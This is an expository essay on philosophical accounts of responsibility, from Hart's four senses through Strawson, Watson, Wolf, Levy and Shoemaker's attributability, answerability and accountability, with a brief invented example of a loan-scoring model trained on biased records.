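# Attributability, answerability and accountability: philosophical senses of responsibility and their use for machine learning systems and datasets

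## What does it mean to be responsible for what a system did?

Responsibility is a relation between someone and a thing that they did, brought about or have to look after. The word covers several such relations, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* dates the noun's arrival in the modern European languages to near the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about governments that had to answer to their people. The older question of when it is right to blame someone for an act goes back at least to Aristotle, and most philosophers who now write about moral responsibility have that question in mind.

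Software has made the word "responsible" harder to use. Dozens of people can work on a program that refuses a loan or misreads a scan, and few of them will ever meet the person it harms. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that arguments about where responsibility lies will be unfocused, or worse, until people say which kind they mean. Andreas Matthias raised another worry in 2004 about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a harm for which, it is argued, we can properly hold no one responsible.

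### Four senses of one word

Most lists of the senses of "responsibility" go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, a duty that came with his post. He drank every night of the voyage and was responsible for losing the ship, meaning that he caused the loss. People whispered that he was insane, but his doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was of sound mind. Porter and colleagues, who adapt Hart's list to AI, take a sound mind for granted and use four senses: causal, role, liability and moral.

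Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. A faulty gasket can be causally responsible for a car's breakdown, though nobody blames the gasket morally. A person can also be causally responsible without being to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. On Porter and colleagues' account, it is enough to be *a* cause, and they use a test from law to decide what counts as one. The contribution must be a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A dropped match and a heap of dry straw can both pass that test for the same fire.

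Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job, office or relationship. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, mentions his duty as a new father to help care for his child. He has that duty before anything has gone wrong, so he can be responsible in this sense without having caused harm, owing compensation or deserving blame.

A person is liable when the law requires them to bear a penalty or pay compensation. Liability usually follows fault, but not always. Duff (2009) points out in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* that a man can be guilty of the English offence of being found drunk in a highway even if police officers carried him there. Duff thinks the conviction is unjust unless the man was there only because he had chosen to get drunk, but the man is liable in either case.

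People are morally responsible for their conduct when their relation to it makes them open to moral praise or blame. They can be morally responsible without being legally liable. Someone who sets out to humiliate a friend at dinner has probably committed no crime and owes no damages, but the friend is still right to be angry.

The four senses affect one another. A parent who neglects a duty of care may be causally, legally and morally responsible for what follows. Porter and colleagues go further and treat causal responsibility as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility. That fits the law of negligence well, but it fits less well with the rule, which they also describe, that an employer has to pay for a wrong an employee committed, since the employer's own conduct may have had little to do with the harm.

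### Control and knowledge

The traditional account of moral responsibility has two conditions. The person must have controlled what they did, and they must have known what they were doing, or at least been in a position to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that philosophers usually take each condition to be necessary and the two together to be enough.

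Duff illustrates two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, with a visitor who knocks over his host's Ming vase. In one version, a child rushing down the hall sends the visitor stumbling into the vase, so he has no control over what happens. In the other, he opens a door and hits the vase, which someone has just put behind it, and he could not have been expected to know it was there. In both versions he is part of the cause of the breakage but is not to blame for it.

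The control and knowledge conditions for responsibility go back to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he counted acts as involuntary when they come about through compulsion or ignorance. His examples include a man carried off by the wind and a man who set off a catapult when he meant only to show how it worked. Aristotle also saw that compulsion is not always clear-cut. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm would rather keep it, but they still choose to throw it. He called such acts mixed, though closer to the voluntary. Modern writers sometimes count three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), for example, splits control into a causal connection with the outcome and the freedom to choose.

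Philosophers debating free will have long disagreed about how much control a person needs to be morally responsible. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything a person does. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can then act otherwise than they do, and that nobody is morally responsible. Compatibilists deny that determinism rules out moral responsibility. On many compatibilist views, a person has all the control that blame requires if they act on their own choice, without being threatened or irresistibly compelled.

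Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. Suppose John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. His mistake seems like a good excuse, unless he threw away the operating booklet unread or walked past a sign above the button explaining what it did. Aristotle took a similar view and cited the double penalties that lawmakers set for wrongs done while drunk.

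The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier failing a benighting act, an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that what they later do is wrong. Tracing blame back to such an act raises the same question about the act itself. If blame always requires awareness, John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he did not know, we have to look for a still earlier failing. Michael Zimmerman and others accept the consequence that much ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing is a mistake. Their opponents reply that it is enough if the person could and should have found out. Courts take a similar approach to negligence, comparing the defendant with a reasonable person carrying out the same function.

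### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Whether blame is appropriate depends on control and knowledge, but a further question is what blame responds to. The most influential answer comes from *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture to the British Academy. Strawson compared two cases in which someone treads on another person's hand, first by accident while trying to help, and then out of contempt or a wish to hurt. The pain may be just as sharp in both cases, but only in the second will the injured person feel resentment of a certain kind and strength. The resentment must therefore be a response to the attitude behind the injury, which Strawson called the quality of the other person's will, rather than to the injury alone.

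Strawson called emotions such as resentment "reactive attitudes", meaning responses to the good or ill will of others. Gratitude is another example. We are grateful to someone who meant to help us, but not, or not in the same way, to someone whose plans happened to do us good. People also have such attitudes on behalf of others and toward themselves. A bystander who sees someone tread on another person's hand out of malice feels indignation, and the person who did it may later feel guilt. Strawson thought all these attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill or regard.

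Strawson thought both sides of the debate about determinism had overlooked emotions such as resentment and gratitude. One side defended blame because it is useful for regulating behaviour, and the other held that blame makes sense only if people have a freedom that determinism would rule out. Strawson argued that we could no more give up resentment and gratitude because of a general theory than we could give up having relationships.

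Pleas about the particular case do soften resentment. They fall into two groups, which later philosophers, following Gary Watson, call excuses and exemptions.

An excuse clears a normal agent of blame for one act. Strawson's examples, "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", match the two traditional conditions. On his account, these excuses work because they show that the injury, despite appearances, did not come from ill will or disregard. We still expect regard from the person, and may resent them tomorrow for something else. Strawson grouped with these excuses the plea that the agent had good enough reason to cause the harm, which lawyers would classify separately as a justification. In Duff's example, a driver steers into a parked car because a small boy has run into the road. That driver claims to have done the right thing, whereas a driver whose well-kept steering suddenly fails claims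 only not to have been at fault.

An exemption removes an agent from a kind of responsibility altogether. When we say "He's only a child", we mean that the ordinary demand for regard does not apply to this agent, or does not yet, and we leave open whether he caused this injury maliciously. Strawson gave severe mental illness as another case. He said we tend to take an objective attitude toward such people and ask how to treat, train or manage them. We may pity them, fear them or even negotiate with them, but we do not quarrel with them. Strawson added that we can look at normal adults this way too, as a rest from the strains of involvement or as an aid to policy, though not for long.

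Critics object that if being responsible is only being the target of these attitudes, a community could never be mistaken about whom it resents. Most of Strawson's successors have therefore revised the view. In the version Tognazzini calls Strawsonianism, a person is responsible when resentment or gratitude toward them would be *appropriate*, whether or not anyone feels it.

### Three senses within moral responsibility

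Moral responsibility may have more than one form. Watson (1996) distinguished two, attributability and accountability. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued for a third, answerability, between them.

- Attributability is the sense in which an act is a person's own because it expresses their character, meaning what they care about and value.
- Answerability is the sense in which others can properly ask a person to justify an act or attitude.
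- Accountability is the sense in which a person is a fitting target of anger, blame or gratitude for how they regarded others.

Some writers use these terms differently. Porter and colleagues, for example, count an outcome as attributable to anyone who caused it voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it, whether or not it reveals anything about their character.

### How a data-driven system is made

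In conventional software, programmers write out the rules. The makers of a data-driven system instead use machine learning to fit the software's behaviour to examples. They collect records of past cases and label each with the outcome they want the software to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. Then they fit a model, which is in effect a formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes a handful and sometimes billions. A training procedure changes those numbers until the formula's results match the labels closely enough. Given a new case, the fitted model produces a score, often between 0 and 1. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, and have the software treat cases above it differently from cases below it. Finally, an organisation deploys the system, using it on people who were not in the records. Nobody at any stage has written complete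 instructions for reaching the result, which is why, as Porter and colleagues observe, the outputs are harder to foresee than those of traditional software.

### The lender case

This invented case uses a much cruder model than a real lender's. A vendor sells a bank the records of 100 past loan decisions from one district, of which 60 are approvals and 40 are refusals. Thirty of the refusals followed a branch's unwritten policy against the district and were unrelated to the applicants' creditworthiness.

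The bank's team fits a model to the records. The model scores applicants by their district's past approval rate, which for this district is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The team sets the threshold at 0.70, and the system refuses anyone who scores below it. An applicant from the district scores 0.60, so the system returns a refusal, which a loan officer passes on to the applicant.

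## What separates attributability from accountability?

Watson wrote his 1996 article on attributability and accountability, "Two Faces of Responsibility", in reply to Susan Wolf. She had argued that a family of theories, including one of his, could explain only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson accepted that these theories leave something out, but denied that what they do explain is superficial.

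### Acting from a real self

Wolf argued against what she called the real self view, which holds that an act is a person's own, and that they are responsible for it, if it flows from what they value. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, explain how the view arose. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes thought that people act freely whenever their own will causes the act. That seems wrong about a kleptomaniac, whose own desire to steal causes the theft. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed that we also look at which desires people want to act on. If the kleptomaniac wishes that the urge to steal did not move her, the theft does not express her real self. In 1975, Watson proposed looking at a person's values instead, and the kleptomaniac may see nothing worthwhile in stealing.

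How people came by their wishes or values does not matter on either version. Wolf (1987) argued that it should in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, using the example of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator called Jo the First. JoJo spends his childhood watching his father and takes him as a role model. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does. He therefore meets every condition of the real self view. Wolf still found it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

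Nobody creates their own values, so if that excused JoJo, it would excuse everyone. Wolf used the legal test of sanity, whether the accused knew right from wrong, to identify something that JoJo lacks and most people have. On her account, a person is responsible only if the self behind the act is sane, meaning that it can recognise and appreciate the world for what it is. This requires normative competence, the ability to recognise and weigh the reasons for and against an act. Wolf accepted that the same condition makes some Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists less than fully responsible, because they could not help having mistaken values.

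In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf wrote that an earthquake or a defective tyre can be responsible for damage, in the sense of being its crucial cause, and that we can call the tyre a bad one. She thought blame on the real self view amounted to no more than this. She used the term "deep blame" for blame that treats a person as a fit subject for discredit. In *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, Angela Smith (2006) illustrates the difference with a hearing test that she failed at school. Her hearing fell below the standard, but nobody could reproach her for it.

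### Watson's two faces

Watson replied that judging a person's values is a much more serious matter than grading a tyre. A person adopts ends, and what they do in pursuit of those ends shows where they stand on questions of value. He took an example from Peter van Inwagen, whose colleague claimed not to believe in moral responsibility but called the theft of his own books a shoddy thing to do. Van Inwagen thought the colleague had contradicted himself, but Watson disagreed. Calling the theft shoddy attributes it to the thief, as the conduct of someone who cares little about "standards of excellence in human affairs". The colleague could make that judgment and still deny that the thief deserves any adverse response. Watson called this kind of appraisal aretaic blame, from the Greek word for excellence.

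Attributability concerns only how a person is related to their own act, while accountability also involves the people who demand certain conduct of that person and what they may do if the person ignores the demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Watson held that when we hold people responsible, we make such demands and respond adversely if they fail to comply.

### Fairness and the case of Robert Harris

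Watson distinguishes attributability from accountability because holding someone accountable exposes them to burdens such as reproach, resentment and sometimes punishment. It is unfair to burden someone for breaking a standard if they had no fair opportunity to avoid breaking it, so a person is accountable only if they had that opportunity. This argument does not apply to attributability, because concluding that a man is cruel does not in itself do anything to him, and the conclusion can be true even if he never had a chance to become kinder.

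The opportunity may have come long before the act. *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (Levy, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who harms her patients because she lacks the skill to do better. She cannot meet the standard now, but she took the job knowing what it required and could have turned it down. JoJo seems to have had no comparable chance. Wolf's point about competence therefore still applies in Watson's scheme, but only as a limit on accountability.

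The argument's scope depends on what counts as a burden. Prison plainly does, but unvoiced resentment is a harder case. Gideon Rosen thinks resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, which would make it unfair toward someone who could not recognise the reasons against the act. If resentment involves only the thought that the wrongdoer showed ill will, it may be a fitting response to JoJo.

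Watson himself gave a reason to doubt that accountability must be so burdensome. In a 1987 essay that Michael Smith quotes in *Gary Watson*, Watson observed that Gandhi and Martin Luther King confronted their oppressors and demanded consideration with little or no malice. If people can hold others accountable without wishing them to suffer, it is less obvious that doing so is unfair to someone like JoJo. The essay also contains a separate reason for sparing such people, which is that a demand makes sense only if its recipient can understand it. On that argument, holding someone with no grasp of morality accountable would be pointless even if it were fair.

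The same essay discusses a real murderer, Robert Harris, who shot two young men dead and then reportedly proposed, for fun, that he and his accomplice pose as police officers and break the news to the parents. Harris had suffered horrific abuse as a child. On Watson's distinction, the murders are still attributable to him because they show how little other people's lives mattered to him, but his childhood bears on how far we may hold him to account. In 1996 Watson suggested that this kind of blame should perhaps be milder when "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly difficult for someone to learn respect for the standards in question. Overwhelmingly difficult does not mean impossible, so applying this condition to Harris requires finding out what chances he had. Harris told his sister that he had had his chance and taken "the road to hell", but he may have been a poor judge of his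 own chances.

Robert H. Wallace notes that Watson's 1987 essay drew a disturbing result from Strawson's theory, namely that extreme evil would exempt a person from responsibility. Watson's later distinction makes this easier to accept, since a man who is exempt from accountability can still be evil, and his acts can still be his own. Craig Agule instead argues that blame and sympathy are both fitting toward a wrongdoer who has suffered terribly, and that they conflict. If so, we may be uneasy about Harris because it is hard to know how to blame him, and our unease may be little evidence of whether he was responsible.

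### The attributionist challenge

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith, Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Talbert reject the extra condition that Watson placed on accountability. Philosophers call them attributionists because they hold that whatever makes an act attributable to a person is enough to make the person open to blame for it. For Scanlon, this depends on whether the act expresses attitudes that are sensitive to the person's judgments about reasons. Contempt for other people is sensitive to such judgments, unlike a trait such as height. Scanlon argues that if someone commits crimes because he places no value on other people's lives, we could hardly have clearer grounds for saying that he is a bad person.

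Angela Smith argues that aretaic blame is either mere grading or full moral blame. If "shoddy" only grades the thief as inferior, as it might grade a manufactured product, then Wolf was right to call the appraisal superficial. If it condemns the thief, it is full moral blame. Fairness may well limit what we do about a wrong, but Smith thinks this is separate from responsibility. If she spread malicious rumours about a friend, she would be open to serious moral criticism but not liable to any official punishment. Scanlon likewise treats whether someone could have avoided a sanction as a question about when we may impose it.

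Smith separates how Harris became cruel from the judgments he made once he was. She says few of us can claim much responsibility for how we became who we are, but we still regard ourselves as answerable for what we now think. She accepts that a brutal upbringing can make the appropriate criticism less serious, but insists that the person is just as fully responsible. Some attributionists add that blame is a form of protest. This fits the case of JoJo, whose prisoners have every reason to protest at being tortured, whether or not he ever had a chance to learn better.

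### The bad and the blameworthy

Levy objects that attributionists confuse being bad with being blameworthy. He thinks that people are responsible only for what they have directly or indirectly chosen, and he keeps the traditional knowledge condition. He calls someone "responsible" when praise or blame is an appropriate attitude toward them, whether or not anyone voices it. He sets punishment aside, so Smith cannot answer him simply by separating blame from punishment.

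One of Levy's examples is Phineas Gage, who was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull and left him dissolute and antisocial. On Scanlon's account, Gage became responsible for his new attitudes once the change was permanent, provided he did not reject them. Levy thinks Gage was disagreeable but not blameworthy. He then imagines a neuroscientist who changes a man's character for the worse and is able to change it back. Whether the man is to blame today would depend on whether she reverses the operation tomorrow, and perhaps on whether the brain tissue she removed has been preserved. That result is absurd, but it counts mainly against Scanlon's test of permanence. An attributionist could drop the test and say that the new values are the man's for as long as he holds them, but would then be blaming the neuroscientist's victim.

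Smith argued in an earlier article that we are responsible for lapses we never chose. When she forgot a friend's birthday, both she and the friend felt that she owed an apology. Levy answers that people can also apologize to deny responsibility. A passenger who steps on someone's foot in a crowded subway and says "Sorry, I lost my balance" is explaining that the step was neither chosen nor malicious.

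Levy's argument about ignorance bears more directly on JoJo. Scanlon had said that a wrongdoer who cannot see why hurting people matters still ignores or flouts what he owes them. Levy replies that nobody can flout a requirement they do not grasp. If treading on plants harmed them, people who walked across a lawn would be causing harm, but they would not be flouting anything. Smith has a good answer to this example. She says people are blameworthy only if they violate a norm that we expect reasonable persons to accept, and reasonable persons have no reason to think that plants feel pain. But this does not settle JoJo's case, because reasonable people do accept a norm against torture. Smith and Levy disagree about whether JoJo is to blame for breaking that norm if he is unable to see its point.

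Smith agrees that a dog can be vicious without being blameworthy. She is reluctant to say the same of an adult, because doing so treats the adult as something to manage rather than someone to reason with. That is a reason to hesitate before describing an adult this way, but it does not show that the description is never true. *Putting the lie on the control condition for moral responsibility* (2008), a reply to Smith, offers a compromise that allows direct responsibility for some things that are not voluntary but keeps a control condition.

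### What to say about JoJo

Wolf expected her readers to doubt that JoJo is responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker tested this by asking students at Bowling Green State University to rate a dictator's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. Thirty students read each version of the story. When the story left out the dictator's upbringing, he scored 5.8 on average. JoJo, who in their version grew up in a country cut off from the outside world, scored 4.77, and nobody judged him entirely free of blame. In another version, he spends a year abroad and learns that other leaders treat their subjects with respect. He scored 4.93 in that version, which is not significantly different from 4.77. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that readers saw JoJo as ignorant, and partly at fault for it, without thinking him incapable of learning. The survey makes it hard for Wolf to rely on a shared intuition. However, it does not favour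 the attributionists over Watson, because students who only meant to condemn JoJo's character might also have called him blameworthy.

Each position has drawbacks. Wolf has to say that JoJo is not responsible in any deep sense for torturing these prisoners. Watson can say that the cruelty is JoJo's own and condemn him for it, but must accept that it may be unfair to hold him to account, and explain how such condemnation falls short of full blame. The attributionists can endorse the prisoners' resentment, but must accept that a person can be blameworthy without ever having had a fair chance to avoid it. On Levy's view, if JoJo could not have known better, he is a bad man, but nobody is justified in resenting him. The prisoners could instead resent his father, Jo the First, unless Jo the First was brought up in the same way.

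## What are Shoemaker's three types of responsibility?

David Shoemaker thinks mixed reactions, such as condemning JoJo but hesitating to blame him fully, are often correct, because a person can be responsible in one way and not in another. In *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), he developed the three types of responsibility from his 2011 article into a full theory and tested it on people whom others find hard to judge.

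### Mixed feelings about marginal agents

Shoemaker calls these people marginal agents. They include people with psychopathy, autism, dementia, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a mild intellectual disability, and people with terrible upbringings. In *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018), he observes that some autistic people make good decisions once they have all the facts, but find it very hard to recognise some of those facts, especially when that means reading other people. Someone in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease may be unable to make good decisions about the future but still be kind. Earlier theories tended to put such people either wholly inside the community of responsible agents or, more often, wholly outside it.

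Strawson thought that we respond to the quality of a person's will, and that severe mental illness exempts people from resentment. But as Watson pointed out, a psychotic person can be hostile and a sociopath can be indifferent to others. Hostility and indifference look like poor qualities of will, so Strawson's theory seems to make resentment appropriate toward people it exempts.

Shoemaker blames the vagueness of the word "will". Philosophers had interpreted it as a person's character, their judgments about reasons (Scanlon's view) or their regard for others (Michael McKenna's). In *Qualities of Will* (2014), Shoemaker argued that none of these alone can account for all our responses to marginal agents, and that we should accept all three. We respond to different qualities of will with different emotions, and a marginal agent may be capable of one quality but not another.

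### From fitting emotions to types of responsibility

The theory starts from what Shoemaker calls sentiments, emotions that people in all cultures have and that can persist even when a person judges them misplaced. A sentiment consists of a feeling, an appraisal and a tendency to act. His example in *Response-Dependent Responsibility* (2017) is amusement, which combines a pleasant feeling, an appraisal of something as amusing and a tendency to laugh. The tendency to act is the main thing that distinguishes one sentiment from another. Admiration may feel much like amusement, but it does not make people want to laugh.

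A sentiment is fitting when its object has the features that the appraisal ascribes to it. Fit depends only on this, not on whether one should have or show the emotion. If a joke told at a funeral is funny, amusement fits it, even though the mourners should try not to laugh. A man angry at a friend for missing dinner may stay angry for a while after learning that the friend was in a car accident, but his anger no longer fits.

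Shoemaker uses fitting sentiments to work out what types of responsibility there are. Anger, for example, appraises someone as having slighted somebody. If the anger is fitting, that appraisal is correct, so the person must have the capacity to slight people. Shoemaker finds three families of sentiments directed at people as agents. Each appraises a different quality of will and requires a different capacity, so he concludes that there are three types of responsibility.

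In 2017 Shoemaker defended a stronger claim about the family that includes anger. He argues that people are blameworthy because anger fits them, whereas most philosophers think that anger is fitting because its target was already responsible. He draws an analogy with humour. Laurel and Hardy failing to get a piano up a flight of stairs, a friend's impression of Christopher Walken, and Swift's *A Modest Proposal* are all funny, and Shoemaker thinks all that unites them is that amusement fits them. One theory holds that they are funny because they are incongruous, but a Dalí painting is incongruous too and may only baffle people.

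On this view, a whole society can still be mistaken about whom to blame, because what matters is whether anger would be fitting, not whether people feel it. Shoemaker's three types do not depend on this view. Someone who thinks that emotions are fitting because a person is responsible can still treat fitting emotions as evidence of responsibility.

In a review of Shoemaker's book, also titled *Responsibility from the Margins*, Abelson considers the objection that anger must also be deserved and that nobody deserves it without free will. Shoemaker replies that free will might affect only how severe a response the person deserves, not whether a response is appropriate. Abelson thinks a critic could still object that humans' tendency to get angry at slights does not show that they ought to. The idea of fit answers part of this objection, since an emotion can be common and still not fit its object.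 It does not explain why we should go on having such emotions at all. Strawson thought that this question needs no answer from outside our practices, but Shoemaker's book sets that claim aside.

### Attributability: admiration and disdain

When someone shows a pattern of generosity, for example, people who notice it tend to feel uplifted, admire her and want to be like her. Disdain is the opposite response. People who feel it look down on someone and want to be better than that. Awe and veneration are related to admiration, and contempt and hatred are related to disdain. All of these are appraisals of a person's character.

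Shoemaker describes character as a deep self made up of cares and commitments. Cares are emotional dispositions. A woman who cares about her brother will be frightened when he falls ill and relieved when he recovers, whatever she thinks of him. Commitments are a person's evaluative stance, or what she judges worthwhile. Frankfurt and Watson, whose theories Wolf criticised, each identified the real self with one part of a person's psychology. Shoemaker thinks cares and commitments both belong to the person, and usually form clusters in which they strengthen or moderate one another. He notes in *Qualities of Will* that when people who usually act from the heart follow a considered judgment instead, they may be acting out of character.

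In another review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) expects some readers to resist this account of cares. They may doubt that a care unconnected to a person's evaluative judgments is a good basis for moral assessment, or suspect that such judgments are present even in the cases Shoemaker describes as free of them.

Someone needs a deep self to be responsible in this sense, and animals and very young children may not have one. An adult with one may still act from a compulsion that reflects nothing she cares about, and that act is not attributable to her. But people with scrupulosity, a compulsive disorder, have obsessive moral worries that can fit their own values, so what they do because of those worries may still express their character. Attributability does not require normative competence, so we can fittingly disdain a cruel man even if he cannot see what is wrong with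 cruelty.

### Answerability: pride and regret

When we regret a decision, we feel pain, judge that we decided poorly, and tend to decide differently in future. Pride involves judging our decision favourably and tending to go on judging as before. Both feelings concern our own judgments, whereas we usually admire or get angry at other people. Shoemaker explains this difference by saying that we care about how others decide mainly to improve our own decisions. For example, people ask what Jesus would do because they want to know what they should do. We also respond to other people's judgments with related feelings, such as approval, disapproval, disappointment and irritation.

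Regret involves wishing one had chosen differently, so it makes sense only for someone who could see a case for the alternative. Shoemaker thinks that when we ask people to answer for an act, we are asking why they did it instead of not doing it. Suppose a woman sells her late father's house because she needs the money. That explains why she sold it, but to answer in Shoemaker's sense, she must also be able to say why the money mattered more than keeping the house in the family. If she could see no reason to keep it, she could tell us what attracted her to selling, but not why she chose that over the alternative. Shoemaker calls the reasons she would lack "instead of" reasons.

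Answerability therefore requires normative competence, which Wolf thought JoJo lacked. Scanlon requires only that an attitude be sensitive to the person's judgments about reasons. JoJo can easily say why he has a prisoner tortured, but on Shoemaker's account he is answerable for it only to the extent that he can see some reason not to do it.

A competent person may also have an attitude that did not come from her judgment. In *Empathic Control?* (2022), Shoemaker lists hypnosis, brainwashing, phobias and compulsions among the things that excuse people from responsibility for such attitudes.

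### Accountability: anger and gratitude

Shoemaker uses the term "agential anger" for the emotion in resentment and indignation. It includes feelings of heat and aggression, an appraisal that the target has slighted someone, and a tendency to confront the target and demand that they acknowledge what they did. He speaks of slights because he thinks people can be fittingly angry at conduct that is objectionable but not morally wrong. Gratitude involves a tendency to return someone's goodwill. Both emotions involve an appraisal of a person's regard for others, meaning how seriously that person takes them.

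*Empathic Control?* uses the example of a party to show how regard differs from judgment. The host plays music so loud that his neighbour can't sleep, and he doesn't turn it down. He may dislike her and treat her sleeplessness as a reason to keep the music loud. He may see it as a reason to turn the music down but give it too little weight. Or he may be having so much fun that he never thinks of her. In the first two versions he judges reasons badly. In the third he makes no judgment about her sleep, because it does not appear to him as a reason. Shoemaker thinks it is fitting for her to be angry at him in all three versions.

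For Shoemaker, regard is a way of perceiving other people that comes from empathy. It requires imagining someone else's interests as that person sees them, as things that matter. Someone who does this tends to go on seeing those interests as reasons and to share some of the other person's feelings about them. Working out what other people want is not enough, because psychopaths can do that and use it to exploit them. Shoemaker also describes a woman whose boss ignored her at a meeting. Her husband imagines being there, gets angry on her behalf and starts planning her complaint, but he does not see that she wants him to understand what it was like for her.

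Blaming people for what they fail to see is harder to defend than blaming them for what they choose. A logic student may pay close attention to an argument and badly want to understand it, but cannot understand it just by deciding to. Shoemaker replies that people with a working capacity for empathy can be criticised for exercising it poorly, while people who lack the capacity cannot. He adds that if responsibility always requires control, we must recognise empathic control as a third kind, alongside control by choice and control by judgment. Those who find that strange could instead blame the host for an earlier choice, such as giving a loud party without planning to keep the noise down.

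An inability to empathise exempts a person from accountability altogether. Someone who can normally empathise may have an excuse on a particular occasion. Shoemaker's example is a nurse who has spent the day with too many suffering patients and has no empathy left for a partner who wants to talk about work.

| Type | Paired sentiments | What they appraise | Capacity required | What can defeat it |
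|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Admiration and disdain | Character | Having cares and commitments | Lacking a deep self; acting from a compulsion that does not express it |
| Answerability | Pride and regret | Judgment | Seeing and weighing reasons against an act as well as for it | Being unable to see reasons against the act; hypnosis; a phobia |
| Accountability | Gratitude and anger | Regard for others | Empathy | Being unable to empathise; emotional exhaustion |

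### Can each type occur without the others?

Shoemaker claims that none of the three types requires either of the others. A person may lack one capacity and have the other two, and someone with all three may do something that involves only some of them. For example, a woman who snaps at a waiter on a whim shows a lack of regard for him, but she may reveal nothing about her lasting character. She is then accountable for an act that is not attributable to her.

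Answerability and accountability are the hardest two types to tell apart. Someone who has regard for her neighbour sees the neighbour's sleep as a reason to turn the music down, so she has access to at least one reason against leaving it on. To separate the two types, Shoemaker has to distinguish between seeing a fact as a reason and judging how much that reason is worth. This distinction has some merit, because a fact can still seem like a reason after we have concluded that it is not one. But it is difficult to see how a person could lose all regard for others and remain fully answerable, since many of the reasons against what we do come from other people's interests.

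Talbert doubts that the capacities separate the types. In *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), he argues that Shoemaker's competence requirements are less well motivated than Shoemaker supposes. Without them, we may be unable to distinguish the types as Shoemaker does.

### Psychopathy

Shoemaker's conclusions about particular conditions depend on psychological evidence, some of which is contested. He holds that we can fittingly disdain psychopaths for their characters, but that they are not accountable, because they lack the empathy that regard requires. His view of their answerability is less clear. The *Precis* allows that regret and pride may be fully appropriate for them. But Talbert quotes the book as saying that they have "serious deficits" in seeing other people's perspectives as a source of reasons, and so are not open to disapproval for judging that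 others' interests do not count. The two statements are compatible if psychopaths are answerable for only some of their judgments. For example, a psychopath who defrauds a pensioner might be answerable for devising a clumsy scheme but not for ignoring what it would do to her.

Talbert finds it odd to say that we may disdain a psychopath's cruelty but may not disapprove of his judgments, since calling people cruel usually includes disapproving of how they judge. He expects Shoemaker to let people call their response "disapproval", but Shoemaker is interested in the emotion that fits the poor judgment of someone who could have judged better.

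Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, challenged the evidence in an earlier article by Shoemaker, which relied on a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair. In that study, psychopaths' moral judgments differed somewhat from other people's, and psychopaths often justified them only by citing "the rules". Shoemaker argued that this was because psychopaths understand other people's emotions but do not share them. Finlay replied that anyone who understood a victim's fear should be able to cite it as the reason frightening her was wrong. Finlay thought it more likely that psychopaths often fail to understand emotions, and noted that they do poorly on some tests of recognising them. There may be nothing to explain, since a survey by Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found no conclusive evidence that psychopaths are bad at moral judgment.

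Finlay also suggested that psychopaths might be like people blind from birth, who can know that the sky is blue without knowing what it is like to see blue. Shoemaker endorsed this interpretation in correspondence, and it fits his later account of regard. A psychopath may know that a victim is suffering without seeing this as a reason to stop. However, Finlay's worry that this makes it too easy to escape blame still applies, since a person need only be unmoved by what he knows. Finlay also doubted that psychopaths are good at weighing even their own interests, because they tend to be impulsive and have little fear. If that is right, they may be less answerable than Shoemaker's *Precis* suggests.

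### Autism, intellectual disability and dementia

Shoemaker also holds that people with what he calls high-functioning autism are attributable and answerable but not accountable, though for different reasons from psychopaths, and this is harder to accept. Suppose an autistic man does not notice that he has hurt a friend, but is sorry and tries to make amends as soon as she tells him. He seems to have had regard for her all along but not to have known that she was hurt. If so, he has an excuse for what he did, but that is no reason to exempt him from accountability. Shoemaker's conclusion could apply only to people who learn of a friend's hurt and still do not see it as a reason.

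Shoemaker takes many adults with mild intellectual disabilities to be attributable and accountable but not answerable. They have cares and commitments and can empathise, but their ability to judge between reasons is impaired. It may not be fitting to criticise a woman with such a disability for poor moral judgment, but if she has hurt someone, Shoemaker thinks we can fittingly demand that she "feel what she has done". This is his main example of accountability without answerability, so his claim that the types are independent depends heavily on it. The example works only if she can feel another person's hurt without also treating it as a reason and weighing it against what she wanted.

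People with dementia may lose the capacity for answerability and still be responsible in the attributability sense. Shoemaker thinks that if a man with Alzheimer's disease can no longer plan for his own future but is kind to the people around him, his kindness still belongs to him and it is fitting to admire him for it.

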